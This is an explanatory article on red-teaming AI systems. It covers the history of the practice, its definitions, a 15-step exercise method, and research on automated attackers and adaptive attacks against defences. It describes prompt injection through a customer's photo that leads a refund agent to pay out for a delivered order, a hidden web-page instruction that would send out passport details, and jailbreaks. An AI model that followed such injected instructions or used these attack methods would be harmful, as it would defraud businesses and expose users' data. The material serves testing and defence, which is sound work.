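# Red-teaming in AI risk assessment: how it works, when to do it and how it is being standardised

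## What red-teaming is and what risk assessment asks of it

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it under agreed conditions to learn how it fails. In one early exercise, the company Anthropic recruited crowdworkers to attack an early version of its language model, Claude. They had limited time to exchange text with the model and try to get harmful answers from it. The exercise yielded 38,961 attacks, and Anthropic published them all so that others could try them on other models. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared this exercise with five others in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and noticed that some testers, short of time, kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce and left the rest of the model's behaviour unexplored.

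Red-teaming is structured testing of an AI system from an adversary's point of view, to find failures and harms. The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, members of the public or other AI programs. Some are outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, which is called embedded assessment. An exercise starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what skill, access and resources, and to what end. The attacker might be, for example, a teenager with a free account or an intelligence service that has stolen the trained network. Safeguards are any measures that should prevent harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or checking who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

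The judge is the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A finding is a failure that the team has documented, with the conditions under which it occurred. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a failure, according to the judge. If 12 of 400 attempts did, the rate is 3 per cent.

A red team starts by asking what an adversary would want and how they would try to get it, which may not involve breaking into a computer system. This differs from a penetration test, in which hired experts look for ways into a particular system. Red-teaming also differs from a benchmark, which scores every model in the same way on a fixed set of test items. A benchmark makes models comparable but covers only what its makers thought of beforehand, whereas a red-teamer who sees an attempt half succeed can change the wording and try again.

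### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began in the Prussian army. In 1812 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented a table-top war game to the king of Prussia, and in 1824 the army adopted his son's improved version. Two teams sent written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces and hid any troops the other side could not have seen. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea of a red team to these colours. The term dates from the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

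In computer security, *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called the existing methods of checking system software "quite primitive", since they consisted mainly of experts searching the source material by hand for holes. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered the use of independent teams that posed as attackers of classified systems in the 1980s. *Keep telling yourself*, a news release from Sandia, a US government laboratory, describes how one such team worked. The testers asked a client's executives about their "worst nightmares" to find out what most needed protection. They assumed that an attacker could learn the system's design, used only attacks that were already public, announced them in advance, and still got in. Afterwards they reviewed the record with the client, including how long the defence had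 held.

Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes red-teaming as a field of study connecting security, AI safety and responsible innovation.

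Testing a language model differs from testing an ordinary program, which normally does the same thing again when given the same input in the same state. A language model usually draws each piece of its answer at random from a range of likely continuations, so it may refuse a question on one run and answer it fully on the next. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in a hundred runs will almost always look safe to a tester who tries it once. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, therefore want security teams to design exercises that account for this uncertainty by randomising tests and varying conditions.

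Traditional security testing also focuses on different harms, mostly damage to an organisation, such as lost money or reputation. A chatbot can do harm without anyone breaking into anything, by encouraging a distressed user to hurt themselves or by helping someone plan an attack. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, five participants said that detecting harmful content early was a main concern of their work, and a less prominent one in testing other kinds of system. One of the five oversees a program at a large social media platform that automatically writes comments under users' posts, so the hazard is its ordinary output. Who judges the results matters far more than in computer security, because reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer on fasting is dangerous, but not about whether an intruder reached the payroll database.

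Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than conventional security holes, which programmers can often close with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues point out that more than a decade of research had made little progress against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a program misclassifies them. An engineer usually cannot find a faulty line to fix, because a model's behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values that nobody wrote. Some conventional flaws, in processors and internet protocols, are similarly hard to repair, and the industry responds by blocking the known attacks and adding further layers of defence. A flaw found in an AI model often needs the same treatment, because the recorded prompt is only one of a whole class of prompts that would work.

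### The definition in Executive Order 14110 and the broader view

The best-known official definition comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe development and use of AI. The order describes AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developers. Most often, dedicated teams use adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the potential for misuse.

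This definition is wider than the usual one in computer security. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, it covers more than security and does not strictly require adversarial methods, which it describes only as the most common ones. Feffer and colleagues found it too vague to serve as a basis for rules. It does not specify which risks an exercise should be able to catch, who besides the developers should take part, how the team should report its findings, or whether red-teaming is enough without other evaluations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, but the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave later that year closely follows the order's wording.

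Military writers often use "red-teaming" more broadly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as the independent use of "structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" to help someone make a better decision or a more robust product. The UK Resilience Academy's notice *Red Teaming Handbook* still gave that definition in April 2026. Red-teaming in this sense examines plans and beliefs. The Ministry uses a separate term, "red cell", for a team that mainly takes on an adversary's viewpoint, and notes that people often confuse the two. Under these definitions, much of what AI companies call red-teaming is the work of a red cell.

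*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a task force of the US Defense Science Board, uses "red team" for groups that play the adversary, act as devil's advocate or provide independent judgement. In each case, an organisation sets up the team to challenge its own plans and assumptions. A former member of US Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, called the job "an internal audit of thought".

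One of the Board's historical cases shows why the challenge has to be real. In May 1942 the Japanese fleet command spent four days playing through its plan for the attack on Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set their rulings aside. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague reply. The exercise had found the plan's decisive weakness, but nobody prepared for it, and at Midway enemy carriers did appear on the flank.

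In AI, a red team with the narrower brief tries to make a finished medical chatbot give dangerous advice. The broader brief also includes asking, before the chatbot is built, whether it should give this advice at all and what its makers are assuming about the patients. Majumdar and colleagues argue for the broader practice, spread over seven stages from a system's conception to its retirement, because once a product is finished it is too late to question the reasons for building it. The Defense Science Board saw the same problem in military programmes, where managers too often called in a red team only after major trouble had begun. But it also warned that a heavy-handed early challenge can condemn a promising idea.

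If any critical discussion of a project counts as red-teaming, a company can truthfully claim to have done it without much testing. Feffer and colleagues accept the term as a "big-tent idea" for many kinds of evaluation, but argue that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". Structured testing at least leaves a record of attempts and findings that others can examine. Critically examining assumptions is still useful for deciding what to test and for noticing when a test has left out something important.

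### Model, system and agent

An exercise also needs a defined target, which may be a model, a system or an agent. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The system is the product around it: the company's standing instructions, the filters, the account checks, the databases the model can consult and the screen the customer sees. An agent is a system that plans and acts through tools, for instance by running code, sending email or making purchases. The target need not be on sale, since developers often have their own staff use a new model before its public release, which is known as internal use.

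Testing a travel assistant's model alone can show that the model will write a convincing fraudulent email when someone words the request cleverly. Testing the whole system can show whether a customer of the travel company could get that email despite the filters in between. If the assistant is an agent that reads hotel websites and books rooms, a website's owner could also hide an instruction in a page to forward the traveller's passport details. In this attack, called prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest. The user has done nothing wrong, so testers who only type rude or dangerous questions into a chat window would never find it.

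Red-teaming results do not carry over reliably from one test object to another. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that with the right controls a secure system can contain insecure parts. They also cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams, which shows that whole systems are rarely tested. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its conventional software. A real attacker has no reason to stick to one kind of attack and will use whichever is easiest.

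Red-teaming an agent also involves testing its interactions. Majumdar and colleagues describe an agent as repeatedly reasoning, acting, sensing and adapting while it interacts with people, other agents and its surroundings. Some failures may arise only from these interactions, so a tester has to follow a whole course of action and its effects, whereas a single reply might have been enough to assess a chatbot. At a workshop that Carnegie Mellon University summarised in *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari listed the test target first among the things to specify before an exercise, including whether it is the model alone or the broader system, which version it is, and which safeguards are switched on.

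### The steps of a risk assessment

Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, estimating how likely and how severe they are, and judging whether they are acceptable. The next step is treatment, which means reducing the risk, accepting it or abandoning the product. Heidari said at the workshop that red-teaming is a potentially powerful method for identifying and assessing risks, but does not replace a comprehensive risk management programme. Red-teaming contributes much more to some steps than to others.

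Red-teaming is strongest at identifying risks, because one success is enough. For example, the planning questions listed by Feffer and colleagues include the case of a chatbot that might give out a recipe for explosives. If a tester gets a working recipe by asking for it as a scene in a novel, that establishes the failure without any statistics. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that none exists. The team may have lacked time or skill, and in the crowdsourced exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, harms that took more effort to provoke may have gone entirely untested.

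Estimating risk requires much more information. The likelihood of harm depends on how many people would want the recipe, how many of them would find wording that works, whether the recipe is correct, whether they could have found it elsewhere, and how many would use it. The severity depends on what they would do with the result. An attack success rate bears only on how many people would find wording that works, and it is an imperfect guide even to that, because it comes from attempts that testers chose for looking promising, not from what the public would type. Specialists disagree about whether red-teaming should try to measure risk at all or only find failures.

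Testing cannot supply the standard for judging whether the risk is acceptable. Feffer and colleagues propose that the team write down the threshold of acceptable risk before the exercise begins, which makes it harder to change the threshold once the results are in. The people responsible for the product decide whether to accept the risk. The red team can show them in detail what a failure looks like, which may well change what they are willing to accept.

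Red-teaming findings are directly useful for risk treatment. The record of a successful jailbreak gives engineers a specific failure to fix, and the same team can attack the system again once they have changed it. Feffer and colleagues also propose that the developer name the person responsible for the fix and state how it will be checked. Heidari reported that the public accounts of the six industry exercises often gave no specifics of what the developers had done about the risks, or no evaluation of whether it had helped.

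## How an exercise is planned and run

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into 15 steps. The first five prepare it, the next five plan and carry out the attacks, and the last five deal with the results. The institute, a government body, wrote the guide for companies that build or offer products containing language models. It revised the 2024 first edition after trying the procedure on a system that looks up documents before answering.

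Suppose an online shop wants to red-team its customer-service agent. The agent reads customers' orders and messages, including any attached photos, and can refund up to £150 without staff approval. The shop rents the language model from another company, but its own programmers wrote the agent's standing instructions, a filter that screens incoming messages, and a program that issues a refund whenever the agent requests one. The fraud team gets an alert if one account receives more than three refunds in a month.

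### Preparing the exercise

In step 1, the product's manager or the security department proposes an exercise, with its purpose, cost and schedule, and senior management decides whether to go ahead. Step 2 is to secure the money, people and tools. Step 3 is to write the plan, which starts from a description of the system: how information moves between its parts, which parts the company built and which it bought, what each part has permission to do, and which defences already exist. The shop's diagram would show that nothing checks the agent's refund requests, which a tester chatting with the model could easily miss.

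The plan also lists the attackers to imitate and the points where they could get in. The shop's threat model might read:

> A dishonest customer wants money. They have an ordinary account and at least one real order, can send messages and photos for a month, and can copy tricks from public forums. They cannot see the agent's instructions or enter the shop's network. A second attacker knows a customer's name and email address and wants to find out the customer's home address.

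In step 4, the team prepares a place to run the tests. Attacking the live system is the most realistic option, but it may slow the system down or, if the system learns from its users, damage it. Where live testing is too difficult, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests using a close copy, but warns that results may differ. The shop uses a copy with invented customers and a payment service that records refunds without sending money. The institute also advises teams to ask colleagues to suspend monitoring alerts where necessary, since an exercise can set off many of them. But the final write-up should state whether the system's operators noticed the attack, and they would have little chance of noticing it with the alerts off. The shop therefore keeps its fraud alert running and sends the warnings to a separate mailbox.

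In step 5 the team agrees with the product's manager on whom to call if something goes wrong, when to stop and how to repair any damage. The shop's stopping rule could be:

> Stop all tests and phone the duty manager if a refund reaches a real bank account, a real customer's data appears in any output, or the live shop slows down. Resume only when the duty manager and the red team leader agree. If a tester finds a method of getting refunds that any customer could use today, report it the same day and continue testing.

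The last sentence follows the institute's advice to pass on urgent flaws without waiting for the report. The team also has to be ready for a real attack during the exercise, because staff might mistake it for part of the test.

### Risk scenarios come before attack scenarios

A risk scenario (step 6) states what harm could occur and to whom. The shop writes two:

- Customers get refunds for goods they have received and kept. The shop loses up to £150 an order, many times over if the method spreads online.
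- The agent gives a customer's address to someone else. If the customer is hiding from a violent former partner, they could be injured or have to move.

An attack scenario (step 7) describes how someone might cause the harm, from where and by what sequence of techniques. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend the same order, starting from the possible impact and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. Their team at Microsoft had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The first of their eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people use it, because a model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping with short stories.

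Testers who start from attacks tend to find whatever they already know how to produce. They might get the shop's agent to write a rude poem about the shop, which would do little harm. Starting from the harm also lets people who know nothing about AI contribute. A customer-service worker who has never heard of prompt injection may know exactly how refund fraud works. Most harms can come about in several ways, so if a doctored photo fails to produce a refund, the team keeps the refund risk on its list and tries a forged email next. The risk scenario also gives the judge a standard for success. A refund counts only if it goes through the payment service, because a promised refund hasn't yet cost the shop any money.

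The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests writing risk scenarios in a group. The attack specialist explains what could go wrong, technical staff estimate how feasible it is and how far the damage would spread, and managers estimate the cost to the business, such as lost sales or a lawsuit. On business cost alone, the shop might well rank the refunds above the leaked address, although only the leak could get someone killed. The institute also asks teams to weigh effects on safety, fairness and privacy, which should move the leak above the refunds.

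The list of scenarios should stay open during testing, because some harms come to light only when testers explore what a new model can do. To find out whether one model could run scams, Bullwinkel and colleagues jailbroke it and connected it to speech software. It could then talk a person through a fraud aloud.

For step 7, the institute divides an attack on a language model into three tasks: get the harmful input past the filters or into material the model reads, get the model to produce the harmful output, and get that output past any later checks. In the shop's first attack scenario, a customer hides an instruction in a photo, the agent follows it, and the refund program issues a refund.

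Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones, especially in combination. In one operation, testers wrote prompts in a language rare in training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the product read, which made it write a script calling those functions, and they ran the script to extract private data. Old security holes also matter. One AI product for processing video contained an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources with a specially made video file.

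The team checks each attack for legal, ethical and social problems before running it. If the team decides not to run an attack, the institute still wants high-risk scenarios in the report, so that nobody mistakes an untested risk for a safe result.

### Running the tests and writing up a finding

Step 8, the testing itself, has three rounds. Testers first run many known attack prompts to see which kinds work on this model. Automated tools do this quickly but often report false successes, so a specialist checks the results by hand. The testers then write inputs for this particular system, working backwards from the harmful output they want to produce. In the last round, they attack the whole system and adapt their approach based on its responses. Because an attack can fail once and succeed on the next run, the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the team to set the criteria for success and the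 number of repetitions.

Testers keep records throughout (step 9), including every input and screenshots of every successful attack, so that engineers can repeat the attacks after making repairs. When testing ends (step 10), the team has the temporary accounts closed and the relaxed defences restored. It then works out with the relevant departments what damage each flaw could do (step 11) and writes its report, which the product's manager checks for factual errors (step 12).

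Microsoft's team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. It divides the methods into tactics (the stages of an attack), techniques (the means used at each stage) and procedures (the exact steps for repeating it). Where possible, it names tactics and techniques using two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when such a user triggers it by accident than when it follows a deliberate attack.

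A complete finding from the shop could combine these headings with the details that the Japanese institute asks for:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Test copy of the customer-service agent, 3 March version, all safeguards on |
| Actor | Dishonest customer with an ordinary account |
| Conditions | One order worth £80, which the courier's record shows as delivered |
| Tactic and technique | Getting past safeguards by prompt injection in an image |
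| Procedure | Complain that the parcel never came. Attach a photo of a delivery note with an added line of text stating that a manager has approved the refund. Ask the agent to read the note. |
| Result | Refund in 9 of 60 runs; no refund in 60 runs with the same photo without the added line |
| Why it counts as a success | The payment service recorded an £80 refund for a delivered order |
| Weakness | The agent treats text in customers' photos as instructions, and the refund program does not check the courier's record |
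| Impact | Loss of up to £150 an order |
| Detection | No alert, because each account received only one refund |
| Suggested repair | Make the refund program check the courier's record and pass disputed deliveries to a member of staff |

The second set of 60 runs shows that the added line caused the difference in refunds. Without those runs, an engineer could attribute the refunds to the agent accepting every complaint about a missing parcel. Estimating the shop's losses from 9 refunds in 60 runs requires a separate calculation.

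### Choices that shape the result

Another team could miss this flaw, depending on who its members are and what they have to work with. A generalist may know many jailbreaks but not which answers are dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues used language models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but needed specialists to assess some answers in fields such as medicine. They regard human judgement as crucial even in heavily automated testing. For the shop, a fraud investigator would be more useful than a second expert on jailbreaks. But specialists can misjudge how people will use an AI product. *Organization Matters* reports an engineer's account of an AI therapy product on which psychologists had advised. Their standard questionnaires, the engineer said, often confused or annoyed users when the AI presented them.

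Staff know the system and can start quickly, but they may also share its developers' assumptions. One researcher in the interview study said that testers who know how a model was trained look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires the people who plan and run the attacks to be independent of the product's manager. If the company hires outsiders, the institute recommends a contract that covers confidentiality, security and audits and forbids subcontracting. Outsiders who test without a contract risk legal trouble. HackerOne, a company that connects outside security researchers with businesses, has drawn up a "safe harbor" for good-faith AI research. Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it extends earlier protections for people who test commercial software.

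The team's access to the system also affects what it finds. In black-box testing the team knows nothing about how the system works inside, like most real attackers. In white-box testing it has the design and sometimes the model's internal values, and in grey-box testing it has part of this information. The shop can show testers its own instructions and refund program but not the inside of the rented model, so its exercise will combine the approaches. A white-box tester would see the refund program's weak point in the code, while a black-box tester might run out of time before finding it.

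With more time and computing power, a team can try more attacks and repeat each one more often. To test an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompts describing scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss. They generated 50 images for each prompt, since one would have revealed almost nothing, and labelled the people's genders by hand. They describe such harms as common but hard to measure, partly because nobody knows how often similar prompts would have the same effect. Automation lets teams run more tests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built a free tool, PyRIT, to do this.

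Instructions can narrow a test before it begins. A participant in *Organization Matters* who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. His manager also told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. The instruction kept testers from checking that assumption. The shop should have its testers try known attacks first, because dishonest customers will try them.

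### What organisations do with the findings

In step 13 the product's manager turns the red team's report into a final report for the business, with the likely cost of each flaw and possible remedies. Step 14 is the repair plan, which may combine an emergency measure with a slower, more thorough one. For example, the shop could send every refund request that includes a photo to its staff today and rewrite the refund program next month. Once management has approved the plan, the red team disbands. In step 15 the company checks that the repairs work, attacking the product again if necessary. The people who do this will rely on the original team's records.

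Under this arrangement, the manager whose product failed must explain the failure to senior management. *Organization Matters* suggests why that is risky, drawing on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, among them company staff, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert. More than half had less than a year's experience. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after the software was finished, when any serious finding means expensive changes and a late release. One contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders needed to win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the furious leadership ordered the attacks to stop.

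Other companies accepted the findings but did as little as possible about them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would pursue another company. Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than the teams defending the system. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

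The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and personal recommendations, so the study cannot show how common such behaviour is, in China or elsewhere. It does show how a company can follow every step of a procedure and still learn little. The shop could reduce this danger by sending senior management the red team's own report alongside the manager's, and by agreeing before the tests who may stop them and for what reasons.

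At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies. The company put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude in their last lesson that this work never ends, and that it can realistically aim only to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They draw on their own experience, presented mainly through five cases, which shows that the failures they describe occur in real products but not how often.

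### Harm to testers and limits on what they may test

Testers may spend their days eliciting and reading material that most people would find deeply upsetting. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers stop when they need to and giving them mental health support. Most of the companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Image and video work was especially hard. One woman said managers at her company had gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography from men to women, because they thought the work harmed the men's health and saw the women as less likely to quit. This is one person's account, but it shows how a company can reduce complaints about harmful work without making the work less harmful.

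Some tests are illegal. A tester who gets an image generator to produce a sexual image of a child has created an illegal image. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends that child-safety specialists and lawyers help decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a lawful substitute. For example, with legal approval, a team might send prohibited requests to a filter while the image generator is disconnected. This would test the filter, but not what the generator would produce if the filter failed.

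Illegal material can also turn up when nobody is looking for it, so the Technology Coalition, an industry body, advises companies to decide in advance how they will handle and report it. In the United States, reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The coalition has written a standard form that identifies material as coming from tests, so that investigators do not search for a suspect or victim as they usually would. It also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report, since a company that tests more thoroughly will usually find more.

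Britain is creating a legal route for some of this testing. Making or possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is already a crime there. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool adapted to produce them, with up to five years in prison. According to a Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act lets the government authorise organisations to possess such tools for suitable purposes, such as testing what they can do. The new offence did not take effect as soon as the Act became law.

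American companies face more uncertainty. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but stricter federal laws still apply. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* for a narrow federal exemption, or at least a public letter from the Justice Department protecting such tests. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks the states to protect good-faith work to prevent abuse material, but state laws can't shield testers from federal prosecution.

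## How people and programs search for failures

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a customer could send the shop's refund agent 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages. Most would be nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, so a red team has to search. A person or program proposes an input, the system responds, and a judge scores the response to guide the next proposal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most attacks that adapt to their target as a loop of this kind, in which the attacker proposes several inputs at a time, selects the most promising ones and updates its method for the next round.

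A judge that reports only success or failure gives an attacking program no guidance until its first success. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second model rate every attempt from 1 to 10 in one of their automated attacks, and they gave the attacker both the score and the target's reply. Attacking programs can also exploit flaws in the judge. One of their attackers learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence.

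Experts, crowds, language models and agents search for failures in different ways. An expert makes few attempts but can learn a great deal from each. If the refund agent answers that only a manager can approve a request, a fraud investigator may notice that the agent cannot check who the manager is. A crowd adds people with different jobs, languages and ideas of harm, though many of them will try only what comes easily. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of inputs, but these tend to resemble what was common in its training text, and it may neglect the same subjects every time. An attacking agent can also plan by reading the replies, choosing among methods and recording what has worked. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that removing one such agent's record of past attacks lowered its attack success rate by 26 percentage points and raised the cost.

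### The two studies of 2022

Two studies set the pattern for later work, one with human attackers and one with a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for Anthropic's exercise and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At every turn, the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to catch a failure, and the researchers used the choices to train a model that predicts how harmful people will find a reply. At the end, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

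The workers did not know which model they were attacking. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion learned values, and four versions of each:

- a plain model, with one sample conversation to make it act as an assistant
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful
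- a model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. Prompting had been effective in earlier tests with fixed prompts, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that those prompts were less hostile than people's attacks. Choosing the best of 16 replies gave the most protection, partly because the model often evaded the question. Only the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger. But this trend appeared in the scoring model's ratings and not in the workers', and these models had been trained to get high scores from that same scoring model.

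About 50 of the crowd workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Some of them reused a template, asking for insults about one group after another, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code as well as prose. Anthropic's staff found that the model trained with reinforcement learning would become offensive when asked to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the published dataset. Reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

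In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a program instead of a crowd to search for failures. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion learned values. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. In the simplest version, the researchers gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and had it write the list. Gopher wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

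To raise that rate, the researchers showed the attacking model examples of questions that had worked, then trained it on such questions, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing offensive replies. The last method pushed the rate above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot gave offensive replies when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the training led the attacking model to ask this repeatedly.

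A penalty for straying too far from the original model kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded. At one setting, the questions were about as varied and as effective as a set that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier study. The human questions were themselves offensive more often, at 36 per cent against 19 per cent or less for the automated ones, which suggests that people and programs were finding different failures. It typically took only a few minutes to find an instruction that made the program test for a new kind of failure. Perez and colleagues used such instructions to catch the chatbot giving out real people's and hospitals' phone numbers as its own.

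### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

The "invisible" problem recurs in much newer systems, because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the attacking model writes a group of attacks with the same goal. The judge gives each attack a reward *r*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training program then calculates each attack's advantage from the group's mean reward *m* and standard deviation *s*:

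*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

A positive advantage makes similar text more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 out of 16 attacks succeed. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, even if all four successes are the same trick in slightly different words. A fifth copy of the trick would get the same advantage as a newly discovered attack that worked, whereas an untried idea would probably fail and get a negative one. The attacker therefore drifts towards attacks that already work.

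Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this drift. A mid-sized open model attacked a smaller one, with success as its only reward, and the smaller model trained on the attacks that had beaten it. To measure variety, Tava converted the attacks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the average distance between eight attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates to the attacker, this distance had fallen to between 61 and 63 per cent of its starting value in all three runs, while the median success rate in training had risen from 4 to 40 per cent. In two of the runs variety increased at first, so an early check would have missed the decline. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the exact figures less certain, but the decline was similar in every run.

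A red team can therefore report thousands of successful attacks that amount to one finding. This repetition may even make the fixes worse. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack.

The obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a variety bonus only to attacks that already succeed well enough, because an attacker could otherwise earn it with varied attacks that never work. One part of the bonus goes to strategies that are rare within the group. The other goes to attacks with an unusual persona, framing or format, so that the attacker cannot collect the first part by putting new strategies into an old template.

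Measuring the second part takes care because software that compares texts mostly detects whether they share a topic. In one test by Song and colleagues, two attacks with the same harmful aim but different strategies scored about 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical, while two with the same strategy but different aims scored about 0.35. The researchers therefore remove information about the aim before comparing attacks.

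Against three leading models, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival method. Although it was trained only against a small open model, it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 71 per cent of the requests in a standard test set when given ten tries per request. Different models were weak against different strategies, so an attacker that relies on one strategy could make a model look safe only because that strategy fails on it.

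In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding attacks for differing from earlier ones slightly reduced success on familiar kinds of goal but improved it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why. Another way to get varied attacks is to vary the goals in advance. OpenAI had one model brainstorm examples of forbidden advice, then trained a second to get ChatGPT to produce each one.

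A third possibility is to keep changing the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that trained alongside a varied set of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures such as successful prompt injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. However, Tava's defender also kept learning, and the attacks still became less varied. Changing the target is probably not enough without a wide range of defenders and situations, which OpenAI's system had.

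### Tests that adapt to a defence

A fixed test set usually contains attacks that worked on some earlier model. It takes few resources to run, but developers can tune a defence to known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

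Three of the defences add wording to the model's instructions, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters meant to detect attacks. The remaining two rely on a hidden check, such as running the agent again with a different request to see whether it still takes the same actions.

The table shows some results for prompt injection against agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack was a standard template. The adaptive attack was a program that kept a pool of attempts, had a language model rewrite some of them, and tried the new versions, up to 800 times in each scenario.

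| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
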